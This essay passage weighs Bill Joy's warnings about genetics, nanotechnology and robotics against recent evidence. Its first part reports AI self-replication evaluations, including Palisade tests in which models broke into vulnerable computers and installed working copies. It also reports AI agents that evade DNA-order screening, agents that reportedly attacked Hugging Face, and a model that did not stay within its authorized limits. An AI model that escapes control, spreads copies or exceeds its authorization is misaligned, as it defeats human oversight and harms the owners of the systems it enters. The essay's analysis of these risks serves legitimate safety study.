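An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and use other programs. Such an agent might adapt when a method fails, which would remove one of the main limits on ordinary computer worms. To copy itself fully, it has to transfer its weights, the numbers that determine how the model processes information, to a computer powerful enough to run them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the institute uses to test the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Eleven of the evaluations covered obtaining the weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of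 the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent.

That is a large improvement in about two years, but 60 percent is not the chance that a model would escape and replicate. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install copies and keep them running. If a model had an independent 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴). A model that could retry failed steps would do better, and one that had to avoid detection would do worse.

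The tasks are also simplified versions of real actions. The UK AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. The institute added in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

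*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tried to measure the second of these by testing more than 20 agents under realistic working pressures and recording how often, and how severely, they replicated without control. It reported that significant risks were common, and that an agent's success rate at replication poorly predicted its risk. It argues that danger requires ability, opportunity and intent together. The absence of spontaneous attempts in the British tests is therefore less reassuring, since agents may behave differently when copying themselves would help them finish a job.

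In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported tests of the whole process. It put models on a network containing computers with deliberate security flaws and instructed them to break in and install a working copy. tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći* gives the success rates:

| Model carrying out the task | Model it installed | Success rate |
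|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Smaller Qwen model | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

Only the last two rows show self-replication. The weights of Claude and GPT are not public, so those models instead installed Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes GPT and Claude as copying themselves, which makes the 81 percent sound more alarming than it is.

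In one run, a Qwen model spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single command. It took two hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still active when the researchers stopped the experiment. This was a chain rather than an explosion. For the number of copies to grow, each copy has to produce more than one successor on average before someone removes it:

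successors per copy = attempts per copy × chance of success per attempt

To spread, a copy would need more than three attempts at a success rate of 33 percent, and more than five at 19 percent. Even a poor replicator could therefore spread if it had time and found enough vulnerable computers, while one with a high success rate could die out on a well-monitored network. Palisade's results give an estimate of the success rate on weak machines, but not of how many attempts a copy would get elsewhere.

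Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that people were rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the study, thought the test environment was much less secure than a real company's network with even moderate monitoring. According to Futurism, he told The Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes to each new computer would make a lot of noise. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than a hundred million times the size of Slammer. Compression can make it several times smaller, but it is still enormous for a worm. Defenders can detect the traffic if they are looking for it, as with the heat from Freitas's replicators.

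The newest results concern smaller models and poorly protected household devices. On October 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform the many steps needed for replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simpler tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic expected small models to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and expected such replicators to spread slowly. The 2026 date is the company's own extrapolation, and going from partial to full security may be harder than the trend suggests.

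Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems." O'Reilly similarly observed that malware has copied itself for decades. An agent that could work out how to enter an unfamiliar device would be new, and Anthropic considers this ability an advantage over ordinary malware.

How people could stop a replicating model would depend greatly on who holds its weights. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it by turning them off, much as an operator could stop broadcast assemblers by cutting the signal. A model with public weights is more like an assembler that carries its own plans. Anthropic warned that a replicating model would have no central off switch, and recommended strengthening the systems such a model could spread to. This would also help against ordinary worms, so it would be worth doing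 even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

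## Mass destruction within reach of small groups

The last of Joy's four dangers, the deliberate use of GNR by an individual or a small group, mostly concerns genetics. Germs that can replicate and kill millions of people already exist, while assemblers have yet to be invented. Joy was thinking of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and releases a new and highly contagious disease. He wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

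Joy feared knowledge-enabled mass destruction because genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) differed from twentieth-century weapons. A nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. Governments did most of the work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, whereas corporations were developing GNR to make money. Joy thought "knowledge alone" would be enough to misuse these technologies.

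His argument has three premises:

- Dangerous knowledge will spread to individuals and small groups.
- People who have the knowledge will need little else.
- Self-replication will turn a small release into mass harm.

Joy did little to defend the premise that knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction. He pointed out that GNR would not require large facilities or rare materials, but it would still require ordinary equipment, supplies and skill. Most people who bought a violin and a book on how to play it would still play badly, because skill takes practice.

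### How far a disease can multiply the harm

The premise about self-replication holds for contagious diseases. In the simplest model,

new cases per case = R₀ × s

Here R₀ is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and s is the share of people who are not immune. If R₀ is 2 and nobody is immune, one case leads to two, then four, and about a million in the twentieth round. If half the population is immune, each case leads to one more and the outbreak does not grow.

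The 1918 influenza pandemic infected a third of the world's population in just over a year and killed an estimated 50 million people (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005, *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*). That was roughly 3 percent of everyone alive. A disease can therefore cause mass destruction, but this one fell far short of the extinction Joy warned about.

Other germs, such as anthrax, multiply inside a victim but rarely pass to anyone else, so the harm they do depends largely on how much an attacker releases, as with a bomb. But an attacker cannot control where a contagious disease spreads. This probably deters most governments and terrorists, though it would not deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

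### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, and its full genetic sequence went into GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil had written a rebuttal to Joy five years earlier, but the two now agreed. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in The New York Times, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the sequence "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb. They thought the virus would be easier to make than a bomb because it required no plutonium or enriched uranium. They estimated that a bomb might kill a million people in a modern city, while a deadly and highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions.

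They wanted scientists to publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helps explain why the virus was so deadly, without the whole sequence. Researchers who gave suitable security assurances might still receive the rest. They also called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses. Their argument was more careful than Joy's in 2000, because they conceded that making the virus from scratch would be difficult, though "far from impossible."

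On October 5, before the protest appeared, Anthony Fauci and Julie Gerberding, who ran the federal infectious disease institute and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had defended publication. They argued that the techniques were not new, that anyone with the will and means could already use them, and that openly sharing the results would help scientists prepare for the next pandemic. The research had shown, for example, that the H5N1 bird flu then circulating in Asia had acquired five of ten genetic changes associated with human-to-human transmission in the 1918 virus. They thought the certain benefits far outweighed "any theoretical risks."

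The bird flu example is a good reason to do the research, but it does not fully answer Kurzweil and Joy, who would have let scientists publish individual mutations. A better reason to release the whole sequence is that other scientists might find something in it that the first team missed. Fauci and Gerberding's point about techniques also partly weakens their own case, because if the methods were already available, the sequence may have been the main thing an attacker lacked.

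They also stressed that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had unanimously endorsed publication. But the board's review was a weaker safeguard than this suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted on it only at the last minute. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, maintained that the journal could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because the research was not classified.

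The board was less accommodating in late 2011, when it reviewed experiments that made H5N1 able to spread through the air between ferrets. It asked *Science* and *Nature* to remove certain details but could not legally compel them, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. The board later reconsidered, and both journals published full papers in 2012.

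The 1918 virus may be less dangerous now than it was in 1918. Hathaway (2005), in *Scientists Resurrect Deadly Flu Virus*, reported that scientists did not think it was likely to be a significant threat to human health. There has been no known attack with it since, though two decades without one is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The episode still supports Joy's premise that dangerous knowledge spreads. Kurzweil and Joy compared taking the genome back to getting horses back into the barn.

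### What written instructions leave out

Laboratory workers have a great deal of tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge they cannot put into words, such as how a healthy dish of cells looks or how gently to handle it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, considers the need for it one of the main obstacles to making such weapons.

Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent samples and extensive written procedures to other facilities. The staff there could not produce the weapons until the designers came to help. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. Even after the designers had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting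 the procedure to the new site took three more years of experiments and tests.

Some tacit knowledge belongs to a person, who may not be aware of it, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. A lone attacker could therefore lack knowledge that no single expert has. Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that turning a germ into a weapon takes further stages of development, each requiring different skills.

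The Soviet case is better evidence about governments than about terrorists. Stepnogorsk was trying to mass-produce a military weapon, whereas a small group might settle for something much cruder, especially if the disease were contagious. But the Soviet staff had money, facilities, samples and training, and the written procedures were still not enough.

Tacit knowledge may also become less of a barrier over time. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded this barrier. A video can show a hand movement that a written procedure leaves out, although the viewer still has no one to correct a mistake.

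### Attempts by small groups

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It then turned to a chemical, sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley finds that organizational and management problems held back Aum and South Africa's small state program much as they held back larger programs. Secrecy made these problems worse by restricting how people could share knowledge.

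The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If so, he already had the skill, the equipment and the anthrax. The biologist in the novel *The White Plague* is also an expert. Both are examples of the serious harm a trained person might do, but neither shows that knowledge alone would let an untrained person do the same.

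This record is small, and none of the attacks used a disease that spreads easily from person to person. It also reflects motives as much as ability. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answers that most people do not want to commit it. The article adds that those who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI could change this by giving expertise to malicious but otherwise average people.

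### Testing whether AI helps beginners

AI models score well on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions. Leading experts averaged 22 percent, beginners using AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent without human help. The beginners apparently didn't get the most out of the models, though they may also have used older ones.

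Such scores influenced the developers' safety decisions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Laboratory tests with beginners are needed to find out whether they actually do better with AI, since the companies said only that they could not exclude it.

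In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no procedures, and their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use AI. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

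The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The trial's planners and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had both expected AI to help a great deal:

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. Refusals by the models do not explain this result, since the researchers used versions without the usual safety filters. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

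Other measures were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

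The trial only partly supports the idea that tacit knowledge is the barrier. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if they needed to see the work done. But more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill. RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio later analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could fix this, even if they could not teach every manual skill.

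### What newer models could change

All the models in the trial date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and no similar trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on this trial for evidence about laboratory work. It also describes a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but on tasks done entirely at a computer. It therefore remains unclear whether knowledge is enough. The trial is evidence that it was not enough for most beginners in 2025, even with the equipment and materials provided.

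The evidence that knowledge spreads has become stronger. Steph Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the AI models she and her colleagues tested, which anyone can download, were about as capable as the leading models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. Guerra adds that getting information from a model is only a small step toward an attack, because a person would still have to obtain materials, produce and test the agent, and release it.

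Robots might take over some of the skilled manual work. GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. But a small group would still have to own such a laboratory or persuade its operator to accept the work.

A large improvement in beginners' skill might increase the overall danger by a smaller factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the panel that had forecast the trial's results predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI. For example, beginners might account for a quarter of the present risk, and people who already have the skill, including those who cause accidents, for the rest.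 If the beginners' share grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would be 5 × 0.25 + 0.75, or twice the present risk. But this forecast concerns a hypothetical trial, and the same panel greatly overestimated how many people would succeed in the real one.

Suppliers can still refuse to sell an attacker the necessary materials. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the United States has imposed new rules on orders for synthetic DNA to make bioterrorism harder. But the September review reports that AI agents were better than the typical human expert at evading the screening of such orders, so suppliers will have to improve their checks as the models improve.

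## Giving up dangerous research as a remedy

In his essay, Joy ruled out both leaving the Earth and building shields, and so arrived at relinquishment. He did not expect defenders to keep up with attackers in any of the three GNR technologies.

Some people had suggested colonizing the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel to a star system, build copies of themselves and send the copies on to the next. Joy noted that people will have to leave Earth in about five billion years anyway, but if Kurzweil and Moravec were right, they might have to leave by the middle of this century. He asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, and he suspected that the settlers would bring their problems with them. Joy did not point out that the probes support his suspicion, because they are self-replicating machines themselves, and people who could safely release them into the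 galaxy would have little reason to flee from such machines at home.

Joy's example of a shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet nuclear missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defenses might let through only a few percent of the missiles but called a shield over the whole country "nonsense." If a shield stopped 97 percent of 10,000 warheads, 300 would still get through. A shield against replicators would have to do better, since a single survivor could rebuild the population.

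Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system that would protect the living world from dangerous replicators. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a system from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the living world. He thought shields against genetic engineering and robotics had similar problems, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

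Joy argued for giving up dangerous research by ruling out the alternatives, but he considered only a few, which weakens his argument. He did not consider safer designs, such as assemblers that stop working without an outside signal, or ordinary regulation of the riskiest products. He also did not distinguish a shield that patrols the whole planet from modest defenses such as vaccines. Five years later, he and Kurzweil called for a huge program to develop defenses against viruses, so he evidently no longer thought all such work was too dangerous.

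### What relinquishment would require

Joy never listed the research he wanted people to give up, but he said they would first have to agree, as a species, on what they wanted and where they were going. Without agreement, he expected an arms race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) that would be very hard to end once it began.

Giving up dangerous research would also require checking that everyone kept the agreement. Joy thought this had been easier with nuclear technology in 1945, because its commercial and military uses were fairly separate and instruments could detect radioactivity. Companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for ordinary markets, so inspectors would need access to their computer networks as well as their laboratories. He proposed new protections for intellectual property to make this acceptable, and he expected strong resistance to the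 loss of privacy.

He wrote that verification gets harder the more closely legitimate work resembles the work people have given up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors visit 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are breaking the rules. They catch nine of the ten, but because the work looks so similar, they also wrongly suspect one in twenty of the innocent laboratories, which gives them nine real cases and about 500 false alarms. If they wrongly suspected only one innocent laboratory in 10,000, they would have nine real cases and about one false alarm.

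Because inspectors would miss things, Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even at high personal cost. He cited Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later called on all scientists to stop developing weapons of mass destruction. Joy accepted that he would have to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, but he did not yet believe that.

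### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. President Nixon announced it in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explained that the United States would be safer if it didn't develop such weapons, because developing them would take an enormous effort but others could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

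The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in the early 1970s that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk was part of it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992.

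Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect, because the convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much of what Western governments learned came from defectors, including Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, in 1992. This supports Joy's emphasis on whistleblowers, but both men came forward more than a decade after the convention took effect.

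Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also running a secret program until he visited their sites in December 1991. Without verification, a rival may therefore doubt even an honest renunciation.

Joy wrote that GNR would need a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons," but diplomats were still negotiating that regime in 2000. The United States rejected their draft the following year, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets. Joy had foreseen both difficulties for GNR.

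His main precedent is also weaker because the United States gave up little. Biological weapons were unpredictable on the battlefield, and the country still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also gave up little knowledge, whereas Joy wanted people to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself. The convention prohibits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but scientists may still study anthrax to develop a vaccine.

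He also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a better example of verification. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed its declared weapons much more easily than they can find hidden ones.

### How much to give up

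Kurzweil agreed with Joy that people should give up some research and thought they disagreed only about how much. He considered it impossible to abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, because the field results from countless separate projects that each make something smaller. A ban would require deciding which of these projects belonged to the field. It would also sacrifice treatments for disease, and research would continue underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on dangerous expertise.

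Kurzweil supported this by quoting Kaczynski's argument that technology is indivisible. Medical progress, for instance, depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich industrial economy. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers were deeply entangled but thought the benefits were greater.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would give up developing machines that can replicate in the natural environment, as proposed in the Foresight Institute's guidelines, and continue with the rest of nanotechnology. He also wanted regulators, defenses tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance. His proposal would therefore also reduce privacy, though he discussed this less than Joy did.

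He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He argued that people take the threat fairly lightly because most viruses don't kill anyone, and that they would respond far more vigorously to a lethal replicator. But programmers developed antivirus software by learning from many failures, and users could restore their files from backups. A vigorous response would be less useful against a replicator that killed people the first time defenses failed.

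Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. In excerpts published in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still can't tell whether cars have done more good than harm, but Joy wanted them to judge inventions in advance. This is a good argument against banning a broad technology with many uses. It's much weaker against banning a machine whose only special ability is to multiply in the wild, because the danger is clear without weighing a century of mixed consequences.

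### Whether bans would disarm the defenders

Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, an organization devoted to radical technological progress, called relinquishment unworkable and unethical in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no chance that six billion people would all give up technologies that promised them health and wealth. He argued that if only some people gave them up, they would be "disarming the responsible" and leaving the technologies to people full of hatred. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and use their lead to build defenses.

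Max More was right that universal agreement is unlikely, but efforts to limit nuclear weapons, his example, have partly succeeded. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. An imperfect restriction can therefore be worth having. It is worth less against replicators, because one group that breaks the rules could do irreversible harm.

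Freitas and Merkle made the objection more clearly, arguing that attempts to block research on molecular nanotechnology would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defenses. The world would then face dangerous machines with no countermeasures. They supported a ban on the most dangerous machines but wanted responsible groups to move quickly on the rest.

Whether they are right depends on whether a ban would delay attackers or defenders more. Suppose that without a ban someone could build a dangerous replicator in 10 years, while defenders would need 15, leaving five years without protection. If a ban delayed the replicator until year 30 and the defense until year 50, the unprotected period would grow to 20 years. But if it delayed the replicator until year 60, the defense would be ready first. Freitas and Merkle expected the defenders to lose more time, which is plausible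 if only law-abiding researchers obey the ban, but less so if attackers depend on published results that the ban would also stop.

The law professor Glenn Reynolds claims that Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets resulted in German missiles falling on London. This is weak evidence, since almost seventy years passed between the law and the missiles, and the British government could have developed rockets itself. The Treaty of Versailles is a more useful case, and shows how a narrow ban may push researchers toward technologies it leaves out. It limited Germany's heavy guns but did not mention rockets, which gave the German army a reason to fund them.

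Joy's objection to shields would stand even if bans fail, because the failure of a ban doesn't make a shield safe. Freitas's most ambitious defense called for about 10^21 microscopic monitors. If only one in a trillion malfunctioned, a billion would be faulty. A billion microscopic machines would do little harm if they couldn't replicate, so Joy's comparison to autoimmune disease is persuasive mainly for shields that can copy themselves, and is not a reason to avoid heat sensors or air filters.

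According to Freitas and Merkle, by late 2003 Joy was arguing that the technologies would not stop on their own and that people should "give the good guys a head start." They presented this as an admission. His new argument is closer to their position than his essay was, but restricting access to dangerous results could also give defenders a head start.

More's ethical objection was that relinquishment would condemn people to diseases that new technology might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might save them from an infinite loss. He thought Joy had made relinquishment look like a small sacrifice by giving too little weight to the people it would leave to die.

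Whether relinquishment would save lives overall depends on the numbers assumed, as a rough calculation shows. Around 2000, about 50 million people died each year. If relinquishment delayed treatments that could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 50 million deaths. If it also reduced the risk of a catastrophe that killed all six billion people by one percentage point, it would save 60 million lives on average. Counting future generations would make Joy's case far stronger. But More thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding, in which case the delay would lead to deaths without preventing a catastrophe. He also valued the pursuit of knowledge so highly that he might have rejected relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival.

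But More thought it might make sense to give up inherently dangerous methods voluntarily where safer ones exist. He, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle all accepted some narrow form of relinquishment, so their dispute with Joy was largely over whether to give up whole fields of research.

### The danger that relinquishment misses

Narrow relinquishment could help prevent runaway replication and destruction by small groups, because both require someone to make a particular thing first. Preventing displacement would require giving up most research on AI and robotics, the kind of broad ban Kurzweil thought impossible. Relinquishment would help even less with dependence on machines, the danger that first made Joy uneasy, because no particular discovery causes it.

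A hospital might use a program to decide which patients to treat first. The program may need only ordinary statistics, which nobody would call too dangerous to study, so an inspector would have no violation to report. To prevent dependence on such programs, people would have to give up certain uses of knowledge they already have.

Joy thought the last chance to assert control was approaching quickly, but he was thinking of a sudden breakthrough in self-replication. People could also lose that chance by becoming dependent on machines, without any breakthrough.

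Joy quoted Henry David Thoreau's complaint about dependence, "we do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us." He also quoted a line from Thoreau that suggests a better remedy than relinquishment, that people are rich in proportion to what they can afford to leave alone. People who wanted less from machines would probably delegate less to them. But Joy did not explain how a company could want less without losing out to competitors that wanted more.

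### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists came much closer to what Joy had asked for when they warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things mostly use only one. Their proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

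Some of the scientists who warned against creating mirror cells had wanted to create them. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started working toward a mirror cell around 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes two American government grants in 2019 for designing and building such cells. Adamala and Glass now think research toward mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence emerges that the risks are acceptable.

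The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* warns that immune systems in people, animals and plants might not respond to a mirror bacterium, because they recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect. It would find fewer usable nutrients, though The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that someone could engineer it to digest more.

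Much of the warning about mirror bacteria is extrapolation, and scientists could not fully confirm it without making the organism. Giving it up therefore also means giving up the most direct way to test the warning. Such restraint fits Joy's definition better than the ban on biological weapons does, because it limits what people try to learn as well as what they build.

The case against making mirror bacteria also avoids the main objections to Joy's proposal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave countries a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria don't exist yet and seem to offer little benefit. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and can yield useful drugs without anyone making a whole organism. Those working on defences would probably lose little too. In slides for the National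 Academies, which advise the American government on science, the researchers who wrote the warning judged that countermeasures were feasible but unlikely to prevent widespread harm.

Governments and international bodies have begun to respond, but there is no binding global ban on the research. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum on how to govern the research. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. A conference in Singapore discussed the question in late September.

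The United States has gone beyond recommendations. Its policy of July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which mostly means experiments that could make germs more harmful. A footnote extends the prohibition to creating mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), violators can lose federal support for up to five years, and agencies have up to 120 days (until mid-November) to issue their guidance. Because the policy works by restricting federal funding, a privately funded laboratory could still do the research.

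In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States commit not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. This resembles Nixon's decision. The reasoning is strong, because a country gains nothing by matching a rival's mirror bacterium if either one could spread everywhere. Kalra and colleagues also want the United States to work openly with China and to monitor compliance, since secrecy could create the competition the United States is trying to avoid. They warn that there may be few reliable signs before someone succeeds in creating mirror life.

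Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. Work on mirror drugs and work on ordinary synthetic cells could each make it easier to create a mirror bacterium. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from normal molecules that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The scientists who issued the warning want such research to continue, but the same methods might one day work with mirror parts. At a National Academies workshop, individual speakers thought that it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk and that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism.

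The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria don't believe that anyone is now trying to make them, according to The Biologist. But Think Global Health reports their estimate that someone could do it in 10 to 30 years, so two years of restraint are weak evidence that it will last. Restraint will be harder to maintain when the last steps are cheap and a single laboratory could take them out of curiosity.

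### The AI pauses of 2026

Advanced AI is harder to give up than mirror bacteria because companies already sell it and many people find it useful. Even so, two of its developers paused some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked the software company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

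In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the public release, planned for October, of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

These pauses are meant to be temporary. OpenAI intends to continue once it has better safeguards, whereas relinquishment would mean not building a kind of system at all. Competition also makes a longer halt difficult. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Max More made a similar argument in 2000, warning that cautious developers who stopped alone would leave the technology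 to others.

An open letter in July called for developers to pace frontier AI, the most capable systems. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Outside evaluators would provide some of the verification Joy wanted, but pacing would only slow the building of powerful AI, and Joy wanted people to decide not to build some things at all.

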